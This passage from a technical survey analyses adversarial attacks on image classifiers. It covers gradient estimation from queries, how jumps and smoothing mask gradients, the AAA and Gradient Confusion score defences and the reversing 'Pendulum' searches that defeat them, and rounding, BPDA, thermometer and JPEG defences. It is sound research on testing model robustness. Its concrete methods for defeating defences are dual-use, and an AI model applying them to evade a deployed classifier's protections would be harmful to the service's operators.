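*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares averaging exact gradients with estimating the gradient from function values in robot simulations, where jumps are common because objects either touch or miss. Its simplest example is a function that jumps from 0 to 1. The smoothed function has a slope of 0.4/μ at the jump, but the exact gradient is zero at every sampled point, so the average is also zero. Because the samples don't vary, this wrong estimate looks certain. Estimates from function values do detect the jump, because some sampled points land on one side and some on the other.

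Averaging exact gradients can also give a slope that the smoothed loss doesn't have. On the sawtooth described earlier, every exact gradient is 1, but the smoothed sawtooth is nearly flat, with a slope within 0.015 of zero at a radius of half a tooth. For the same reason, a white-box attacker who applies EOT to a rounding defence and keeps the true derivative of the rounding step averages only zeros. BPDA avoids this by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to compute gradients.

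The difference affected whole optimisation runs in Suh and colleagues' simulations. When the task was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall, optimisation with exact gradients stalled on a flat region, while optimisation with gradients estimated from function values reached the optimum. In a tennis-like game, a 21-parameter controller trained on exact gradients still missed many balls, while one trained on function values returned balls from different starting positions.

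### Steep ramps and real jumps

Many simulators replace strict jumps with steep continuous ramps, but averaging exact gradients still gives a poor estimate. Suppose the ramp is a thousandth as wide as the probe radius and the attacker stands next to it. A random point lands on the ramp with probability about 0.0004, so 100 exact gradients are all zero 96% of the time, and in the remaining cases one of them is enormous. The average over infinitely many samples is now correct, but the attacker never observes that average. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

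Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced the effect on a steep S-shaped curve. But on standard robot-control tasks they got strong results by controlling the noise of the estimates at each time step, without checking for discontinuities. They concluded that empirical bias played a minimal role in those tasks. Near-jumps do harm only where the optimiser reaches them, so the effect of a defence's jumps needs to be tested on that defence.

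An attacker who only sends queries cannot tell a jump from a steep enough ramp. Suppose an attack makes N queries to the original staircase, and we then replace each jump with a continuous ramp of width η that ends where the jump was. Since N is finite, a small enough η leaves every query outside the ramps (for an attack that makes random choices, with probability as close to 1 as we like). The continuous version then returns the same N answers, so the attack makes the same choices and ends with the same image.

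Ordinary image files store each pixel value at one of 256 levels, so there are finitely many possible images of a given size. Querying a defence with such files cannot show that it is discontinuous, because a continuous function can match any set of outputs at finitely many points.

This undermines Fu and colleagues' argument that a smooth transformation must reveal a reliable direction. A continuous transformation with steep enough ramps can hide whatever a discontinuous one hides. Continuity helps an attacker only if the steepness has a limit low enough to matter over the distance between probes.

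### What optimisation theory guarantees

Mathematicians who study optimisation without gradients usually assume that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a constant K times the distance between two points. A Lipschitz function can have corners but no jumps. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) credits Nesterov and Spokoiny with the first method that guarantees a limit on the number of queries needed for Lipschitz functions. Their method uses the same bell-curve smoothing.

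The guarantees require many more queries as images grow. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) notes that some dependence on the number of dimensions, d, is unavoidable. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a method for a class of functions whose steepness need not have a single limit. Its query count grows roughly as d^1.5, which would mean about 800 times as many queries for an Inception-v3 image as for a CIFAR-10 image. Query counts for real attacks grow far more slowly with image size, as the results for Square Attack showed.

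Results for functions with jumps also go back at least to Gupal and Norkin (1977). In *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes*, Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025) prove that descent on the smoothed function converges when the jumps are bounded, provided the spread of the probes shrinks slowly enough relative to the step size. Their example is a classification score that counts wrongly ordered pairs, which is a pure step function. Convergence here means that the slope of the smoothed function tends to zero. The result doesn't bound the number of queries, and the descent may end at a local minimum where the margin is still positive.

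Jin and colleagues put a number on how large the jumps may be. They assume a smooth trend F and a reported function that never differs from it by more than ν. The measured slope then differs from the slope of F by at most

√(2/π) · ν/μ + ρdμ²,

where ρ limits how quickly the curvature of F changes. The first term is the effect of the jumps, which a wider cloud reduces. The second is the effect of curvature, which a wider cloud increases. An attacker therefore can't escape large jumps simply by probing further and further away.

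The bound is loose for regular steps. A staircase stays within w/2 of a straight line, so at a radius of w/2 the first term allows an error of 0.80. The actual error is 0.014 because errors on neighbouring steps cancel.

Jin and colleagues also show that if ν is below a threshold proportional to 1/d, their method finds an approximate local minimum of F with a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of d. Slightly above the threshold, there are functions for which no method with such a query count succeeds. With unlimited queries, the tolerable ν no longer shrinks with d. Between these two limits, the answers still contain enough information to find the minimum, but for some functions extracting it takes a number of queries that grows faster than any fixed power of d.

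### When jumps do block the estimate

A jump distorts the estimate most when it occurs at the current image and opposes the surrounding trend in the loss. Suppose the loss falls with slope s in the best direction but jumps up by J at the current image. With probe radius μ, the jump adds 0.4J/μ to the measured slope, so the sign reverses once J exceeds about 2.5sμ. For the airplane image and a probe radius of 0.031, a jump of 0.09 in the margin is enough to reverse it. If the attacker doubles the radius, the defender needs a jump twice as large.

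Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues simulated this case with a straight slope, one opposing jump and a method that queries in pairs along random directions. In 2 to 64 dimensions, the outcome changed abruptly at the predicted jump size. When the jump was 2% smaller than predicted, every run got past it and finished within 5% of the permitted error, but when it was 2% larger, every run stayed at the jump and missed by more than twice the permitted error. The probe radius was fixed, so the runs don't show that an attacker with longer probes would fail. Random search also gets past an opposing jump if one proposal lowers the true margin by more than the jump adds.

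Flat cells block the estimate when they are larger than the area the attacker can usefully probe. The effect on security depends on where the defence acts. If a preprocessor maps every image within the perturbation budget to the same output, the network gives them all the same label, so the robustness is real and no adversarial example exists among them. If a score transformation returns one value for all positive margins, the adversarial examples remain, but the attacker can learn only the label. In this second case, cells only slightly larger than the budget may not block the estimate, because the attacker can probe outside the budget as long as the final image stays within it.

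Jumps can also cancel the trend, as in the sawtooth. Short probes measure the slope of a single tooth, so the attacker descends to its bottom, where any further step in the same direction raises the reported loss. Long probes average over several teeth and measure almost no slope. The designer of a score transformation can choose this shape freely, since the reported score doesn't have to follow the true margin. Jumps can also arise inside a network, for example from k-winners-take-all layers, which keep only the largest activations. These jumps depend on the trained weights, so their overall trend has to be measured.

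Finally, the attacker may run out of queries. A steeper loss does not by itself make the estimate noisier without limit. For a single random input and m probes, Suh and colleagues bound the estimate's variance by B²d/(mμ²), which does not depend on the derivative of the loss. But the bound still grows with d, and noise alone can ruin an optimisation. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, trained a denoising preprocessor for a CIFAR-10 network that they could only query. With 192 random directions per gradient, the protected network reached 44.81% accuracy on clean images, compared with 71.80% with exact gradients. By the formula in the previous section, 192 directions give a cosine of about 0.24. An attacker with 10,000 queries is little affected by rounding that raises the number of queries needed by a third, but cannot continue if that number rises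 65,000-fold.

### A needle in a haystack

Some functions defeat every query method, and they don't need jumps to do it. Choose a secret direction v of length 1 at random, let δ be the change to the image, and set

L(δ) = 1 − 2.5 · max(0, v · δ − 0.2‖δ‖),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ and the budget is 1. At δ = v, the margin is −1, so an adversarial example exists. But the margin is exactly 1 unless the cosine between δ and v exceeds 0.2. With 3,072 pixel values, the chance that a given query meets this condition is below 10⁻²⁷.

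Adapting queries to earlier answers does not help, because every answer is 1 until a query lands in the cone around v. The attacker could have chosen the whole sequence of queries up to that point in advance. The chance of success after N queries is therefore at most N times 10⁻²⁷, whether the attacker estimates gradients, searches for signs or proposes random squares. This function is continuous, and its slope never exceeds 2.5. A white-box attacker would read v from the formula and succeed at once.

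The impossibility proofs by Jin and colleagues and by Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues both rely on hidden cones of this sort. In one of Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues' constructions, the true loss is linear, and the service returns zero unless the absolute cosine between the query and the steepest direction exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 alters the answers by at most a tenth of the total drop available, but on a CIFAR-10-sized input, each query has at most a four-in-ten-million chance of getting a useful answer. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically captures only about one fifty-fifth of the available drop, so a defence that suppresses small changes hides nearly everything that an attacker who tries random directions could see.

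The protection depends on the attacker not knowing v. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a related general lower bound on the number of queries, which depends on the entropy, or unpredictability, of the classifier's decision boundaries. Prior knowledge quickly removes the protection. If the slopes were equal within each 4-by-4 tile of a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker would face 192 unknowns instead of 3,072, and about one random tile pattern in six would have an absolute cosine with v above 0.1. A substitute model whose gradient has a cosine with v above 0.1 would provide a useful query immediately.

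An attacker may also start from a misclassified image. In the needle function, all such images lie inside the cone, so a single photograph of a ship would show the attacker roughly where v points, and probes around that photograph would return varying margins. Label-only attacks start this way.

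## Continuous transformations and the direction they leave visible

A steep enough continuous transformation can hide the gradient's direction as effectively as a discontinuous one. Less steep ones are easier to analyse, because the chain rule gives the gradient an attacker will measure.

### What the chain rule preserves

For a smooth preprocessor g, the gradient of the defended loss is

∇[L(g(x))] = J(x)ᵀ ∇L(g(x)),

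where J(x), the Jacobian, lists how fast each output value of g changes with each input value. Suppose g replaces every pixel value with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. A uniform brightening passes through unchanged, while a pattern that raises even columns and lowers odd ones by the same amount disappears. The attacker then measures no slope along the striped pattern. But stripes no longer affect the classification either, so the defence has hidden nothing useful.

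An attacker who queries a preprocessed classifier measures the slope of L(g(x)), which is the loss of the system they have to fool. A smooth preprocessor therefore masks gradients only where the slope near the image is a poor guide to what happens further away. One example is a softened version of rounding,

g(t) = t − (w/2π) sin(2πt/w),

whose slope is 0 at every multiple of w and 2 halfway between. Very short probes from a multiple of w detect almost nothing. Random probes with a radius of w/2 measure a slope within 1% of 1 everywhere.

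A smooth score transformation D that acts on the margin has a simpler effect:

∇[D(L(x))] = D′(L(x)) ∇L(x).

Because the factor D′ is a single number, it can scale or reverse the gradient but can't otherwise change its direction. Wherever D′ is not zero, an attacker who estimates the gradient finds the line the original gradient lies on and only has to decide which way to move along it.

Two queries at the full budget, one in each direction, may show the attacker which direction lowers the margin. For the airplane image, a full step along the correct signs lowers the margin from 1.7 to −0.2, which changes the label to "ship". The attacker sees this change however D alters the scores, because D preserves the winning class. On a real network the loss is curved, so one long step may fail in both directions, and the attacker then has to take smaller steps without knowing which direction lowers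 the margin.

### When the slope is unusable

D′ can be so small that the answers show no change. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities has a slope of 0.26 at a logit margin of 1.7, but only 0.0000006 at a margin of 15. An attacker can still recover the margin from exact probabilities, but if the service rounds to four decimals, it returns 1.0000 and 0.0000 for every margin above about 9.9. Saturation therefore hides a direction only when combined with rounding, noise or limited arithmetic precision.

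D′ is also zero at the peaks and troughs of a curve, and random search can get stuck at a trough.

The third case is a wave, where the result depends on how far the probes reach. Let s be the typical distance by which random probes move the true margin, and τ the period of the wave. If the true loss is nearly straight over that distance, averaging over the probes multiplies the height of the wave by

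exp(−2π²s²/τ²).

The factor is 0.82 when s is a tenth of the period, 0.29 at a quarter and 0.007 at a half. Short probes therefore measure the local slope, which may point the wrong way, while long probes measure only the trend. A designer could also remove the trend, as in the sawtooth, but honest users could then no longer use the returned margin to judge whether the classifier was confident.

### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

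Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence (AAA) that reverses the slope over short stretches of the margin while keeping the long-run trend. It divides the margin into intervals of length τ, 6 by default, and calls the middle of each interval an attractor:

A = τ(⌊L/τ⌋ + ½),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. There are two versions of the defence. AAA-linear returns

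D(L) = A − α(L − A),

with α = 1 by default, so the slope inside each interval is −1. AAA-sine returns, after a trigonometric simplification,

D(L) = L − ατ sin(2π(L − A)/τ),

with α = 0.7. Its slope is 1 − 2πα cos(2π(L − A)/τ), which runs from −3.4 at an attractor to 5.4 at an interval edge and averages 1. The slope is negative over about 43% of each interval. If α were above about 0.73, the lowest trough would fall below zero, a value that the winning class's margin over the runner-up can't take.

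| True margin | AAA-linear returns | AAA-sine returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 |

The defence adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to produce scores with the chosen margin. A second term in the optimisation pulls the top probability towards a calibrated value, one that matches how often such predictions are right. On a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%. Users therefore get slightly more accurate confidence scores, while an attacker who follows the margin gets a misleading slope.

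AAA-linear performed well against ordinary attacks. Square Attack, with a budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, reduced an undefended network to 0.09% accuracy, while AAA-linear kept 80.59% and an adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. Nearly all of AAA-linear's loss came in the first 100 queries, when its accuracy fell from 94.84% to 81.36%. The search then stalled, lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point over the next 2,400 queries. The adversarially trained network lost another 11 percentage points over those 2,400 queries.

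Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve white-box robustness and doesn't apply to transfer or label-only attacks. They tested two adaptive versions of Square Attack, one that searches in the opposite direction and one that searches both ways. The opposite search cut AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%, while AAA-sine's accuracy stayed at or above 76.41% against both versions. However, they ran these attacks with only 100 queries, compared with 2,500 in the main experiments.

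The smoothing formula partly explains why AAA-sine resists short probes. AAA-sine's reversed stretches vanish from the smoothed loss only when probes move the true margin by more than 0.27τ, or about 1.6. In the airplane example, random probes at a radius of 0.031 move it by 0.034, nearly fifty times too little. The same probes would average out a wave with a period below about 0.13. The defence therefore depends on its long period, but that period also gives an attacker long stretches on which the slope keeps the same sign.

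### Reversing the search

AAA-linear is discontinuous. As the true margin falls past 6, the returned margin drops from nearly 12 to nearly 0. Every jump follows the overall trend in this way, but between jumps the returned margin rises steadily as the true margin falls. An attacker who tries to lower the airplane's returned margin of 4.3 therefore pushes the true margin up towards 6 and gets stuck there. An attacker who tries to raise it brings the true margin down to 0, where the label changes.

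At α = 1, an attacker who knows τ can do even better and recover the exact margin, apart from the error that the calibration term introduces. AAA-linear is then a reflection about the attractor, so applying the formula a second time undoes it. For example, a true margin of 1.7 becomes 4.3, and the second application returns it to 1.7. Jumps alone therefore don't protect a score transformation if the attacker can invert it.

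Two groups found a way to counter AAA-sine without knowing its formula or period. The attacker tries to lower the returned margin until a set number of proposals in a row have failed, then tries to raise it until that fails too, and keeps alternating. Fu and colleagues call this the reverse tactic and switch after 23 failures, while Dashtbani and colleagues call it the Pendulum attack and switch after 5 or 10.

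On AAA-sine, a search that only lowers the returned value can get stuck at a true margin of 4.28, where the service returns 0.19. It would then need a single proposal that brings the true margin below 0.035 to get a smaller value. A search that switches to raising the returned value can instead climb gradually to the peak at a true margin of 1.72, then switch back and descend to the decision boundary.

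Fu and colleagues tested this by adding it to Square Attack. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a query budget of 2,500. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Network | Search | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | Reversing | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 |
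| RegNet-Y | Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 |
| RegNet-Y | Reversing | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| MaxViT-T | Standard | 15.1 | 91.9 | 70.5 |
| MaxViT-T | Reversing | 39.1 | 40.6 | 56.3 |

AAA-linear does better than AAA-sine against the standard search but worse against the reversing one, and the shapes of the two functions suggest why. To escape the bottom of an AAA-linear interval, the standard search must cross almost the full 6 units in one proposal, compared with 4.25 for AAA-sine. The reversing search sometimes goes the wrong way, which sets it back further on AAA-sine. There, the returned value rises on both sides of the trough at 4.28, and the wrong side leads up to a true margin of 7.72. On AAA-linear, a wrong turn leaves the image just above the edge at 6, where the next switch can undo it.

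Less specific tactics did little against AAA-sine. WideResNet-50 kept 55.8% accuracy when Fu and colleagues let the search accept worse candidates half the time, and 55.9% when they used simulated annealing, which accepts them with a varying probability. Both figures are slightly above the 52.4% under the standard attack. The reversing search worked because its behaviour matched the defence's long rising and falling stretches.

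Dashtbani and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet-18 with AAA-sine, plain Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images. Pendulum raised this to 74.88% when it switched after 5 failures and to 81.42% when it switched after 10. Successful attacks averaged 115 queries with plain Square Attack and 2,946 with the slower Pendulum, or about 28 cents and $7 an image at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. AAA-sine therefore makes an attack more expensive, but most of its apparent protection came from testing it with a search that never changed direction.

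Fu and colleagues argued from the success of the reverse tactic that a smooth transformation must reveal a reliable direction. The chain rule shows only that each rising or falling stretch reveals a line, so the attacker must find by trial which way to move along it. This is easy when the stretches are long compared with the attacker's steps, as they are in AAA, and gets harder as they become shorter.

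### Turning the gradient instead of reversing it

The gradient is limited to a single line only when the defence transforms the margin alone. A defence that alters all the scores together can make the returned margin depend on the other classes, and its gradient can then point off that line. Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense works this way.

Let f be the difference between the two highest true probabilities and f̃ the same difference in the probabilities that the service returns. For each query, the defence looks for returned probabilities p̃ that

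minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ.

A negative dot product would mean that the exposed gradient points away from the true one. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities, and ξ is 0.5 in the experiments.

The problem is circular because the gradient of f̃ depends on how the returned scores change from one image to the next. To compute the scores for one image, the defence would already need the scores it returns for neighbouring images. Javeri and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the returned logits have the same Jacobian as the true ones. They justify the assumption on the grounds that the returned probabilities are close to the true ones.

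That is a weak justification, because two functions can be close in value and have very different slopes. For example, AAA's returned margin is always within 6 of the true margin but slopes the wrong way. The Gradient Confusion Defense itself aims for a loss that is close to the true one in value but not in gradient.

With the Jacobian J fixed, the best direction for the exposed gradient, in terms of the logits, is −JᵀJ∇f. A numerical optimiser searches for the probabilities that come closest to producing this direction. On ImageNet, it changes the probabilities of only 20 of the 1,000 classes to save time. The defence then rescales the probabilities to add up to one and, if the winning class has changed, swaps two scores to restore it. Computing the Jacobian adds about 15% to the running time.

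Under the same assumption, the exposed gradient gives the winning logit a positive weight and the runner-up's logit a negative one, whatever probabilities the service returns. The defence can change the sizes of these weights and add influence from other classes, but it cannot turn the gradient in an arbitrary direction. This may be why the measured angles are well below 180°.

Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the last column gives the average number of queries in successful attacks on their defence.

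| Attack | No defence | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.38% | 43.41% | 30.71% | 11 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 98.97% | 32.09% | 14.53% | 72 |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.03% | 38.08% | 28.12% | 99 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% | 21 |

The defence did not always perform best. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack succeeded 33.83% of the time against it, compared with 26.74% against AAA-sine. It also distorts the scores more, with an average sum of absolute changes of 0.58 on 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 0.28 for AAA-sine. This average exceeds the defence's own limit of 0.5, presumably because the rescaling and swapping happen after the optimiser applies that limit.

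### What the theorems establish

Javeri and colleagues support their design with two theorems about a service that returns the true loss with probability p and the altered loss otherwise. The first, on gradient estimation, gives an upper limit on the average size of the true gradient over T steps of the attack. The limit grows when the gradients of the true and altered losses are opposed and becomes infinite as p approaches 0, so they recommend p = 0, which is the defence they tested.

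But an upper limit of this kind is a guarantee for the attacker, and weakening it doesn't prove that attacks are slow. Proving that would require a lower limit on the number of queries an attack needs. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis of an earlier defence based on random noise.

At p = 0, the theorem limits only the average dot product of the two smoothed gradients, which must shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. If the angle between them stays well below 90°, the dot product can be small only when one of the gradients is nearly zero. The theorem then implies that the attack continues until it reaches a flat spot in either the true loss or the exposed one. Javeri and colleagues report angles below 90°, so under the theorem's assumptions their measurements suggest that the attacker makes progress.

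The second theorem shows that if the angle between the gradients is θ, then at p = 0 random search wrongly accepts or rejects a random proposal with a probability of at least θ/180° minus a correction for curvature. The correction grows with both the probe radius and the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, a probe radius of 0.031 and an angle of 26.5°, the correction cancels the θ/180° term unless the two gradients together change by less than about 0.4% of their lengths over an ℓ2 distance of 1. Successive gradients in the real attack described in earlier sections had a cosine of about 0.9, so the gradients probably change too much for the theorem to guarantee any errors at that radius.

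Both theorems also assume that the altered loss is continuous, and the second assumes that its gradient changes gradually. The procedure guarantees neither. The optimiser solves a new problem for each image, and between neighbouring images the 20 selected classes can change and the final swap can switch on or off. Some of the protection could therefore come from jumps that the theorems exclude.

### What a 25-degree tilt can explain

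Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the angle, which they measured along 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. The average stayed between 25° and 28°, which correspond to cosines of 0.91 and 0.88, so a step along the exposed gradient would still achieve about 90% of the best possible drop in the margin. On ten ImageNet images, many angles were near 50°, where the same step would achieve about 64% of that drop.

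A tilt of that size should slow an attack only slightly. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, successful runs of Square Attack averaged 112 queries. If progress per query fell to 90% of its usual rate, the average would rise to about 125, far below the limit of 1,000. Without its correction, the formula in the second theorem gives the wrong decision on about 15% of proposals, mostly ones that hardly affect the true margin. Neither effect explains a fall in the success rate from 99% to 31%.

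The query counts suggest another explanation. Against the Gradient Confusion Defense, successful runs of Square Attack needed 11 queries on average. The attack fooled some images almost at once and then made little further progress, as it did against AAA-linear. This looks more like a search caught in local minima of the returned loss than one moving in a slightly wrong direction. Javeri and colleagues say that the measured angles do not establish the cause.

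The angles for AAA-sine also raise doubt, because they averaged only 8° to 10° on CIFAR-10, whereas a function of the margin alone should give angles of 0° or 180°, with a good share at 180°. AAA's calibration term may be responsible, because it keeps the top probability near its calibrated value even while the logit margin moves the wrong way. The measurement may also have used the fixed-Jacobian approximation, which can't detect a reversal in how the scores change between images. In that case, the angles for the Gradient Confusion Defense describe the intended effect rather than the slope an attacker would measure. Comparing the returned scores at nearby images would settle the question.

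The adaptive tests do not settle the question. On ViT-B/16, Javeri and colleagues found that EOT with ten repeats per query succeeded on 24.04% of images and Pendulum on 30.12%. They report the Pendulum result as the worst case, although plain Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% with the same network. They set a limit of 1,000 queries for all their attacks and give no other limit for these tests. If that limit applied, EOT was bound to do badly, because the defence is deterministic. All ten repeats of a query return the same answer, so the attacker gets only about 100 useful queries.

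Pendulum was a fairer choice, but it was built for AAA's regular waves. It raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 26.74% to 40.53% and lowered the rate against the Gradient Confusion Defense. With plain Square Attack included, the highest success rates are 40.53% against AAA-sine and 33.83% against the Gradient Confusion Defense. The newer defence therefore still performs better, but neither adaptive attack was designed for it. An attack that was might use longer steps to escape local minima, or follow a quantity other than the difference between the top two probabilities, which is the only one the defence is designed to make misleading.

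## Quantising and compressing the input

The designer of a score transformation can report almost any margin, but a preprocessor allows less freedom because its output must follow the input in some way for the network to recognise the image. Designers have still tried to stop attacks by rounding or compressing images before classification. Rounding leaves the whole system without a useful exact gradient. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) counted this as a strength. They argued that an ideal preprocessor is complex, non-differentiable and possibly random, which makes it hard to attack even for someone who knows how it works.

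### Rounding pixel values

Bit-depth reduction keeps only a few levels for each pixel value. With k levels, a value x between 0 and 1 becomes

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + ½⌋ / (k − 1).

Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which gives 8 levels spaced 1/7, or 0.143, apart. A perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is less than a quarter of that spacing, so the filter seems likely to remove most perturbations, except those that push a pixel value across the edge between two levels. For example, a value of 0.40 becomes 0.43 with or without an added 0.031. A value of 0.48 becomes 0.43 on its own but 0.57 after the same addition, because the edge between those two levels is at 0.50.

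If the pixel values of an image are spread evenly over the range, 22% of them lie close enough to an edge to cross it in the direction the attacker chooses. Each of these moves by 0.143, and 22% of 0.143 is 0.031, so the average shift is the same after rounding as before it. In the airplane example, about 675 of the 3,072 values change. The margin still drops by about 1.9, give or take 0.07 depending on where the values lie.

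Rounding can even help an attacker when the ℓ2 length of the change is limited. Someone who knows the filter can push each useful value just past its rounding threshold and leave the other 78% alone. For the airplane, this takes a change of length 0.47 instead of 1.7, and rounding then enlarges it to 3.7.

### Computing gradients through a rounding step

BPDA relies on the same averaging. In its simplest form, the attacker treats the preprocessor g as having a derivative of 1:

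∇[f(g(x))] ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

Athalye and colleagues justify this by noting that such preprocessors satisfy g(x) ≈ x, since otherwise the network would no longer recognise the image. The derivative of g should therefore be close to that of the identity function.

Closeness in value is a weak justification for the approximation here too. The 3-bit filter changes a pixel value by up to 0.071, more than twice the attacker's budget of 0.031, so closeness guarantees only that changes much larger than 0.071 will come through. The approximation works for small changes because an image has thousands of pixel values. Most of them don't respond, a few respond too strongly, and the errors largely cancel. The derivative of 1 is therefore right on average, although it is wrong for nearly every individual pixel value.

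The attacker must still run the real preprocessor to find the point at which to evaluate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. This attacks a model without the rounding step, so the attacker can't tell which values have crossed a rounding threshold. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is slightly wrong.

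### Images that rounding protects

The averaging fails when pixel values cluster far from the edges. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all close to black or white. With only two levels, the only edge is at 0.5. Even with a budget of 0.3, an attacker can't move a black pixel past it, so the filter removes the change completely. Only grey values between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross, and in MNIST these occur mainly along the outlines of pen strokes.

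Chen and colleagues used BPDA to attack networks, with a weighted average of the levels as the smooth substitute. The table shows their results for networks without adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy under attack after they retrained the network on rounded images.

| Images and budget | Levels | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
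| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% | 80.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 256 | 91.18% | 0.00% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 77.18% | 38.07% | 41.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 46.44% |

The MNIST gain is real robustness, not masking, to the extent that rounding makes perturbed and clean images identical. Chen and colleagues also derived a certificate, a calculation that guarantees no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, which was useful on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing in many shades of grey, benefits much less from rounding.

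The CIFAR-10 gains after retraining look substantial, but they were measured at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and a stronger attack could lower the figures. At 8/255, Chen and colleagues found that rounding to 8 levels raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack only from 45.50% to 46.80%.

They also tried a method that chooses the levels from the training images. It counts how often each colour occurs and adds the most common one to a codebook. It then discards every colour within a set distance of that one and repeats until the codebook is full. At test time, the preprocessor replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the codebook.

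A good codebook needs colours far enough apart that a small change can't turn one into another, and enough of them for the network to recognise the image. On CIFAR-10 these requirements conflict. With 300 colours, the original network kept 91.3% accuracy on clean images but only 7.6% under attack. With 10 colours, its accuracy was 42.7% on clean images and 16.4% under attack. Photographs contain nearly every shade, so many pixels lie close to the boundaries between codebook colours, wherever the designer places them. Another clustering method gave similar results.

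### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, rounds each pixel value and replaces it with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. The network can learn a separate weight for every threshold, so its response to a pixel value no longer has to be close to a straight line, which was the purpose of the design.

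A change of 0.031 flips one of the ten digits for about 31% of evenly spread pixel values and none for the rest. The change therefore has the same average effect as under ordinary rounding, although the size of each flip's effect depends on what the network has learned.

The designers built their own attack for the discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. When they also trained the network on examples from that attack, accuracy rose to 80%. That figure should have raised suspicion, because accuracy was only 67% on examples transferred from a different network, which should be a weaker attack than a white-box one.

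Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, replacing each threshold's jump with a ramp. The first network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and to 1% at half the budget. The second network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weak attack used in training, which did not make the network robust to stronger examples.

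### Compression and reconstruction

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns in the image instead of pixel values. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder reverses every step except the rounding.

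The table uses larger steps for finer patterns, because people hardly notice errors in them. At quality 75 out of 100, the setting Guo and colleagues used, the steps in the standard brightness table run from 5 to 61, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. If an attacker changes every pixel in a block by 8 with random signs, each pattern's strength changes by about 8. In most photographs the finest patterns have strengths close to 0, in the middle of a wide step, so JPEG erases changes of that size, just as two-level rounding erases changes to black pixels. But brightening the whole block by 8 changes the strength of the uniform pattern by 64, which is eight full steps and survives the rounding. JPEG therefore removes some perturbations completely, and an attacker who knows this can use the others.

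Guo and colleagues recommended two more elaborate methods. Total variation minimisation picks about half the pixels at random and looks for the simplest image that agrees with them. It searches for an image z that minimises

(distance between z and the input at the chosen pixels) + 0.03 × TV(z),

where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A small perturbation raises the total variation, so the reconstruction tends to smooth it away, along with some real detail.

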